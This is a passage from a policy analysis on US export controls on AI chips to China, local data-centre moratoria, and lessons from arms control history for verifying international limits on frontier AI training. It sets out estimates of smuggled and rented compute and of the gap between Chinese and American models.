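| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits on weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on more machines and on the fast memory AI chips need | Tighter |
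| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, another chip designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

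By 2026 Beijing was often stricter than Washington, and China's supply of H200 chips was limited mostly by its own government. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, each of which could reportedly buy up to 100,000. China made them keep most of these chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

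The rule of November 2026 dealt with a different gap, which let Chinese companies legally rent in other countries, such as Malaysia, the chips they couldn't import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the department's own unit, is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

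Congress may go further through the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican published on 8 December. The bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months, give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and make businesses track their chips. Another part, the MATCH Act, would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote a former official who says the drafters softened it. Support grew after questions about whether Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that denies wrongdoing. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

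### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

A chip shortage first raises prices. The H20 performs only about 15% as many operations per second as the H100, although it is good at running finished models. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100 equivalent. Smuggling cases in the same report suggest that a real H100 cost about $25,000 from the manufacturer and about $50,000 on the Chinese black market.

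For the same money, a Chinese developer could buy half as much training compute from smugglers as an American company could buy legally, or less than a third as much if it bought H20s. Under the square-root rule, its research would go at 71% of the speed it could have reached at American prices if it used smuggled chips, or 55% if it used H20s.

Large training runs take longer with fewer chips. A run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would need ten months on 30,000, so a developer with few chips has to wait or train a smaller model. It also has to divide those chips between research and serving customers.

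Chinese developers have themselves described shortages of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources. Executives who want Beijing to allow more imports have a reason to complain, but DeepSeek was admitting a specific weakness in its own product.

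### How much compute China has anyway

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, a falling share that excludes smuggled chips (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

Smuggling adds substantially to China's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways. The first started from indictments and news reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone missing from legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range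 of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The median estimate is about a third of all the compute in China. If American officials had stopped all the smuggling and nothing had replaced the chips, Chinese research would have been about 18% slower under the square-root rule. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10% to 80%.

Rented compute is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low figure matches the median estimate for smuggled compute, and the high figure would be several times all the compute inside China. The controls may therefore have limited where Chinese companies could keep chips much more than how many they could use, at least until November 2026.

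### The gap between Chinese and American models

Most measurements of China's lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which only the developer can run. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI has measured the gap in both general capability and hacking ability, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures it only in hacking. Two independent analyses, *How far behind are open models?* and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, use collections of benchmarks.

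| Source | What it measures | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General benchmarks, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking, recent models | 4 to 7 |
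| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The gap is wider on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public ones. It also depends on the starting date used. GLM-5.3's lag behind Mythos in hacking falls from eight months to about four when measured from Mythos's public release.

None of these figures is the delay the export controls caused. That delay is

gap with the controls − gap without the controls

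and nobody has observed the second term. Chinese companies were behind before October 2022, and they have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates, so they could not have bought as many chips even in a free market. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind the closed models, although no export control limits Amazon's chips.

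The gap gives a rough upper limit on how much the controls have delayed Chinese developers. If they would otherwise have drawn level with American ones, the controls have delayed them by the whole gap, which is between two and ten months on these measures. If they would have trailed anyway, the delay is smaller. The delay could exceed the gap only if China would have taken the lead, or if the controls also changed the pace of American development.

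The gap is surprisingly narrow. Parrack estimates that the leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI), so that ratio would put the Chinese company about 16 months behind in chips. If the ratio had held for two years, the square-root rule implies that slower research alone would have set the company back 11 months. Copying from American developers probably explains much of why the gap isn't wider.

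To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare Chinese developers with similarly funded ones elsewhere, before and after each rule change. Suppose the Chinese gap grew from six months to nine after the controls tightened, while the gap for European companies with similar budgets grew from six to eight. The controls would then account for one month of the Chinese increase. But chips last for years, so a rule's effect appears slowly, and the ban on the H20 lasted only about three months.

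Records of particular decisions are more convincing. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model planned for May after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. This delay of months at a leading company shows how much the choice of chip matters, although Beijing's encouragement was part of the cause.

### Do the controls help China's own chipmakers?

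Critics argue that export controls give China a protected market for its own chips and lead its researchers to get more out of less compute. Beijing has used the opportunity. It preferred reducing its dependence on American technology to receiving the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, which would have increased the compute inside China by about 30% over its level at the end of 2025.

China's domestic production is still far too small to make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if the controls have doubled Huawei's output, the gain is less than 2% of Nvidia's production. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, so China has so far lost many more chips than it has gained.

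The long-run effect is less certain because it depends more on chipmaking machines than on chips. Dutch sales of advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the next year, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of this was probably stockpiling, and those machines could support a rebound. The MATCH Act is an attempt to prevent that, but it comes several years late.

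DeepSeek's R1 model, which performed close to the best American models in January 2025, became the main evidence for the argument that chip shortages push Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also gives the opposite reading: DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally, so the tighter rules had not yet had their full effect. Even with plenty of chips, Chinese researchers would have looked for efficient methods, because a better algorithm is useful at any scale. But DeepSeek published its methods, so any that it found because of the shortage also helped leading American companies.

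### Older controls on supplies

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, and by the 1980s Western estimates often put the Soviet computing industry five to ten years or more behind the West's. Central planning contributed to that lag, so the effect of CoCom is as hard to isolate as that of the chip controls. Companies also evaded the restrictions. In the early 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom for controls on China and finds that such controls are more difficult today. The Soviet Union traded little with the West, whereas China is deeply involved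 in the supply chains the controls are meant to cut.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, restricts exports that could help a country make a bomb. Pakistan got around such restrictions by buying centrifuge parts from many companies, and its buying network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. A bomb requires a fixed amount of material, so even a country that smuggles slowly eventually has enough. But a developer trying to stay near the AI frontier needs more compute each year, so smuggled chips lose their value quickly. An export control that misses some shipments is therefore more useful for chips than for centrifuges.

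### Using the threat of tighter supply

Export controls by themselves don't delay the most advanced AI, because American companies reach each new capability first. They might even speed it up slightly, since chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers. But they can delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. Each month that such a model is delayed gives developers another month to repair software.

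Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggest how control over supply could also slow the leaders. They argue that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", or further trade restrictions, to encourage a deal that slows both countries.

The threat of throttling works by changing what happens if there is no deal. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind and expects to catch up in two years. A pact that slows both countries equally would keep it six months behind, so it would rather keep racing. If throttling would leave it 18 months behind, the company would find that pact much more attractive, and one that let the gap narrow more attractive still.

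Beijing probably would not see it that way. China has turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s, so it may not fear losing them, though losing rented compute, memory and chipmaking machines would hurt more. It can also retaliate by withholding rare earth metals (Fortune, 2025). And it would have to believe that supplies would continue if it kept its side of the bargain, even though Washington has repeatedly changed its policy over the past four years.

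American politics also makes export controls harder to bargain with. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Congress may soon write some of those controls into law. A permanent restriction keeps pressure on China but gives its leaders no reason to make concessions, since they can't get it lifted. Goldstein and Salib's approach needs a president who can tighten supplies if China refuses and credibly promise not to if it agrees. No such offer was public by early December, and Bessent had kept export controls out of the September talks on AI.

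### Local moratoria on data centres

Unlike export controls, limits on data centres restrict the leading AI companies. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that, $46 billion, was only delayed. It counted another $98 billion over the next three months. Counties in Georgia, Indiana and elsewhere adopted temporary moratoria, and by February 2026 lawmakers in at least six states had proposed statewide ones. There is no official national count.

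These sums overstate the effect on AI. They include spending planned over many years, and some of the projects might never have gone ahead. A developer that loses one site can look for another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system and pursued the project outside the city.

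The clearest case of data centre construction moving elsewhere is in Southeast Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed only gradually from 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, went from about 10 megawatts of capacity in 2021 to more than 1,000 three years later, counting sites planned or under construction. Singapore protected its electricity supply, but the region as a whole did not build less.

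If American moratoria did reduce the leading companies' compute by 10% permanently, and compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the companies would reach any given amount of compute about six weeks late. The effect on research would be smaller, because a company short of chips can first divert those that serve customers. A compute cap would instead limit research and protect service to customers.

A national moratorium would have a larger effect than local limits, since the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute. Once companies had finished the sites already under construction, they could expand only by building abroad or by putting better chips in existing buildings. If they couldn't build abroad and better chips increased compute by 40% a year, compute would grow at about 37% of its present pace on a logarithmic scale. AI progress might slow to a similar fraction of its present pace,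 which would delay it by more than seven months each year until a Chinese developer took the lead. A moratorium that let American companies build in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would mostly repeat what happened in Johor, on a larger scale.

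## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the nine cases, those restricted could switch to a substitute. Navies that couldn't build battleships after 1922 built cruisers, and a developer refused a data centre by one county can build in the next. The cases differ in how much delay the measures caused, from none to about a decade. The table compares the cases, with a semicolon usually separating the measures where a case includes two. The estimates for AI come from rough models, and most of the AI measures are less than two years old.

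| Case | Limit on | Binding? | Main substitute | Who checks | Penalty | Duration | Estimated time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Test explosions | Yes in 1958; partly after 1963 | Underground tests, later simulation | Each side's own instruments | Rivals resume testing | 34 months from 1958; 34 years since 1992 | Under 34 months from 1958; up to 18 months for the Soviet Union after 1963; unknown since 1992 |
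| Ships and missiles | Battleships; missile launchers | Yes; mostly no | Cruisers and carriers; more warheads per missile | Each side's own intelligence | Rivals build again | 15 years; 5 years | About a decade for the largest American battleships; none for warheads |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nothing, but countries must declare material | Only for would-be cheats | Secret plants | IAEA | Referral to the UN Security Council | Since 1970 | Unknown, but probably fewer weapons programmes |
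| Production freezes | North Korean plutonium; Iranian enrichment | Yes | Uranium enrichment; better centrifuges | IAEA | Loss of oil; renewed sanctions | 8 years; 5 years | Over 8 years; about 7 years |
| Compute reporting | Nothing yet | No | Better algorithms, if a cap follows | Regulators, from companies' own figures | EU fines of up to 3% of turnover | 1 year in the US; since 2025 in the EU | None known; 2 to 16 months from a proposed cap |
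| Incident reports and hotlines | Nothing | No | None needed | Mostly nobody | Fines under AI laws | Since 1963; since 2026 | None known |
| Staged release and waiting periods | Who may use a new model | For sales; barely for research | Older models | The company | None | Months; 14 days per model | None for research; 9 to 38 days per year |
| Company pauses | Some training runs | Yes | Other research | The company, perhaps with evaluators | None | 11 days to 6 weeks or more | Probably under 25 days at OpenAI; under 6 weeks at Anthropic |
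| Chips and data centres | Exports to China; local building | Yes, with leaks | Smuggled and rented chips; other sites | American officials; local councils | Prosecution; refusal of permits | Since 2022; months or years | At most 2 to 10 months for China; little or none at the frontier |

### Bottlenecks and substitutes

A measure should gain more time if it restricts something developers can't do without. The freezes in North Korea and Iran fit this idea well, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The 1958 test moratorium fits it badly, because designers could keep working without explosions. The Soviet Union may have made up most of the delay within months of resuming tests, but a reactor that stands idle for eight years can't make up the lost plutonium so quickly. Restricting a bottleneck therefore gains lasting time mainly when developers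 can't use the pause to prepare work that lets them catch up afterwards.

AI developers can store up ideas, so a limit on their largest training runs would resemble the test moratorium. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. They would also restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the ban. Efficiency gains can also arrive suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided about two years' worth of ordinary gains.

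SALT I suggests that a limit also has to block substitutes, since both superpowers kept to their launcher limits while multiplying their warheads. But the Agreed Framework delayed North Korea's next bombs by more than eight years even though it did not stop the country from enriching uranium, because an enrichment plant took even longer to build. The substitute was faster under SALT I because the United States had tested missiles with multiple warheads before the negotiations began, whereas North Korea was starting enrichment almost from nothing. Negotiators who can't block every substitute should at least find out how long each would take. Some could be quick in AI, where researchers can move from one kind of experiment to another within days.

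### Time to respond to a breach

The Washington Naval Treaty worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a 1921 British assessment that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" about a new battleship. A rival could then start its own ship in time to respond.

North Korea shows that early warning isn't enough, since other governments had years of it and still failed to prevent the first nuclear test. The United States confronted North Korea in 2002, and it and its allies cut off the oil, but they had no response that would work without risking a war. The case therefore doesn't fit the explanation from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which argues that Washington hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

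In the AI pause that Gan models, growing stocks of chips leave the countries less time to respond, so they need more monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 32 months, but the agreement would not be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the pause from about 19 months to about 25 by making cooperation more valuable.

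Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs, so they can't predict when a real agreement would fail. But they give a reason to doubt that the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project could last its full term without cheaper monitoring or limits on the growth of compute.

### Gains from the other side's restraint

Japan accepted a smaller fleet under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty partly because it also limited the United States, which could build ships faster. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that successful limits have usually served several purposes at once. Some supporters wanted disarmament, others stability, and others an advantage over the rival. Kissinger, for example, hoped SALT I would give the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union.

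A proposal that only one side likes is much less promising. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might say the same of an AI agreement that kept it in second place.

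Export controls are an exception, because they restrain Chinese developers without offering them anything. As a result, those developers have a strong incentive to smuggle or rent chips.

Even a bargain that benefits both sides can fail. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a comparison of 22 agreements, finds that great-power rivalry and numerical limits on national forces are one combination that leads to failure. A US-China cap on research compute would have both features. The Washington treaty also had both, but it lasted almost 15 years.

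### What happens when the measure ends

The 2013 interim deal with Iran is the best example of a temporary measure that led to a stronger one. The Washington treaty had no lasting successor, but it still provided about a decade of restraint. A temporary measure can therefore gain time without a successor, but the restraint then ends whether or not the danger has passed.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. He argues that if an AI agreement simply sets an expiry date, companies can prepare to speed up the day after the limit lapses. Japan did this when it designed the battleship *Yamato* before the naval limits ended.

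Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing more powerful AI. In an emergency, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The naval treaty required two years' notice. A shorter period makes sense for AI because a country outside the agreement could catch up much faster than a navy could build a fleet, but it leaves diplomats very little time to save the agreement.

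### Why inspection can expose too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why countries seldom agree to limit arms, when an agreement could often preserve the same balance of power for less money than an arms race. They argue that a government could remove the fear that it will cheat by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but that the inspectors would also learn things that could help their side win a war. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected country too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

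Their model expresses the need for deterrence as an inequality. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of succeeding in a given period. If it hasn't succeeded, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is the benefit the cheat loses if the agreement collapses, and *G* is the value of having the weapon compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, cheating doesn't pay if

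[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. With invented values of 10% for *λ*, 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the chance of detection must be at least one third. If spies and satellites would detect the programme only one time in five, the countries need inspectors as well.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how inspectors can threaten a government that has no weapons left to hide. Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and to his Special Security Office, and Washington assumed that he was concealing weapons. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security.

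Good design can make the trade-off less severe. When negotiating the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty had narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

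The trade-off doesn't account for every failure, however. The Nixon administration used inspection as an excuse to avoid a ban on multiple warheads.

For AI, better monitoring could make the trade-off worse. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors checking the size of a training run may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. AI tools could help inspectors infer still more from seemingly harmless records, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A government worried about this would share less, making its rival more suspicious and likely to demand more information. Daley recommends systems that reveal only whether a country has complied and let it check what information leaves the site. It is still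 uncertain whether such systems would work against a hostile state.

AI companies also risk exposing trade secrets to auditors, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest. A government can require auditors to keep those secrets and let companies sue any that don't, but neither the United States nor China has a similar remedy if the other's inspectors turn out to be spies.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic about controls on military AI. They compared 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Arms control nearly always failed for technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses were indistinguishable, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone".

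But a cap on all large training runs could avoid the dead zone, because inspectors wouldn't have to separate military AI from civilian AI. The cap would also restrict valuable civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have limited armies without intrusive inspections but deprived civilians of cars and lorries.

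### Agreements that only give warning

Some of these difficulties are smaller when an agreement provides warning without limiting development. Daley describes an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A joint body would compare the declarations with records of chip use and investigate discrepancies. Each country could still train whatever it liked. This would reduce the risk of surprise, and neither government would have to persuade its companies to slow down.

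The agreement would appeal only to countries that don't expect a small lead to become permanent. A government that hoped to gain lasting dominance by building superintelligence first would want to keep its largest training runs secret. Declarations would also miss capabilities that developers get by letting existing models compute for longer. And if inspectors found an undeclared run only after someone had copied the finished model, Daley writes, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

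A warning could even speed up development. A government that learns of a rival's plan for the largest training run yet might tell its own companies to hurry. Reassuring information doesn't necessarily slow a race either. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than Washington had feared. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

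Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes attaching consequences to the warnings. The two countries would agree in advance on signs of danger and on which work must slow or stop when those signs appear. This would fill the main gap in today's incident reporting, which seldom specifies what should happen after a report. One sign she suggests is rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Anthropic has already said that AI is dramatically speeding up its research, so an agreement with that trigger might require a slowdown as soon as it took effect, and could therefore be nearly as hard to negotiate as a cap.

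### What large studies of treaties have found

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40% of these agreements have no oversight. The others provide for independent verification, reports by the parties, or only consultation. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

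The analysis came from a two-day research event and gives every agreement equal weight, regardless of importance. A lack of formal oversight matters less when rivals can see violations themselves, as they could with battleships. The finding is therefore more worrying for AI, where rivals can see much less from outside.

Strict verification doesn't seem to deter governments from ratifying agreements they have signed. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used the same database and found that agreements with more verification mechanisms had, if anything, slightly fewer signatories that failed to ratify. They think domestic politics is a more likely obstacle. This result doesn't refute Coe and Vaynman, because governments sign only agreements whose inspections they can tolerate, and the database can't include the agreements that inspection prevented.

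The broadest evidence comes from a review of 224 studies, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other subjects had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Transparency and oversight made no measurable difference, which is a bad sign for AI measures that rely on reporting.

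The review excludes treaties between only two countries, so it is less informative about an agreement between Washington and Beijing. This also leaves out SALT I and most other American-Soviet agreements. An overall average can hide individual successes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be one. Countries may also accept strong penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case some of the effect attributed to enforcement is due to their intentions.

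Voluntary promises by companies also have a mixed record. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found companies' compliance with their voluntary AI commitments to the White House averaged 53%. The 2026 accord is voluntary too, so signing it is weak evidence that a company will do everything it promised.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that it changes quickly and is hard to detect. All of these differences make it harder to slow AI development.

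AI models are easier to copy than enriched uranium. A thief with 25 kg of uranium-235 has enough for about one bomb, but can run as many copies of a stolen model as their chips allow. A 10-gigabit connection could transfer a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in about 13 minutes. Inspectors can find enriched uranium and dilute it, but they can't be sure of finding every copy of a model. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, since afterwards governments would also have to control how people use it.

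Arms limits usually save governments money, whereas AI limits cost companies revenue. The navies of 1922 gave up ships they could barely afford. An AI company that delays a model loses sales and may lose customers to a competitor, so it has a strong reason to lobby against such limits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules, but their evidence is thin. They mention that Meta withheld a model from the European Union, but Meta gave up a market there rather than moving its research.

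The IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades because a bomb always requires kilograms of nuclear material, but regulators who set a compute threshold have to keep revising it as algorithms improve. Those improvements are also harder to detect than nuclear activity. A nuclear test sends seismic waves around the world and enrichment leaves traces of uranium in dust, but a better training method may leave no evidence outside the company that discovered it.

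### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is much stronger for hardware. Advanced AI chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research.

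MIRI's proposed agreement relies on this scarcity. It would allow people to keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the size of run the agreement would ban, which is slow enough to make a small secret project unattractive.

The protection would weaken quickly if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about three weeks. Nuclear inspectors have never faced such a rapid change.

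Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it shows which policies are unlikely to work. One such policy is relying on secrecy to protect a lead. Soviet spies obtained information from the Manhattan Project despite its exceptional security. A country that plans to use its lead in AI for a last period of safety research may find that its rival is closer than expected.

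### Do partial measures lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of partial measures say these measures build the institutions and tools that a stronger agreement needs. The IAEA, for example, already existed when the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. Scientists also spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a comprehensive test ban, and Daley notes that negotiators later used this work in the 1996 treaty. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and the tools for monitoring AI are still mostly experimental.

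The opposing view is that a partial measure relieves the pressure for a stronger one. The best evidence is the 1963 test ban, which removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public. Poirier and Hoffman also warn that negotiating a treaty can distract from more important initiatives. The White House accord could relieve the pressure for stronger AI measures if Congress decides that company auditors have solved the problem.

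Opportunities for ambitious agreements can also be brief. Hatz cites research showing that governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable. A government that spent such a period negotiating a reporting system might not get another chance at an ambitious agreement. But the radical proposals of the 1940s all failed, so holding out for a comprehensive agreement is risky too.

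MIRI's published proposals don't argue that partial measures relieve pressure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises governments against smaller first steps because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The concern is lost time rather than lost public support. Scher and colleagues are more favourable to partial measures. Their plan includes a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building, because governments might accept these before they are willing to halt AI development.

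The historical cases give some support to both sides, but most of the successful ones were very slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after the IAEA's founding, START I came 19 years after SALT I, and a comprehensive test ban treaty took 33 years. Iran's interim deal led to a fuller agreement in about 20 months, partly because the parties had designed it for that purpose and had to keep renewing it. Even 20 months is a long time in AI, since time horizons would grow nearly fiftyfold over that period at METR's current rate.

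A partial AI agreement is therefore most useful if it quickly produces something a stronger agreement would need. Tested monitoring equipment is a good candidate, because it would let the United States and China stop training without switching off most of their chips. That would make a later agreement far easier to accept.
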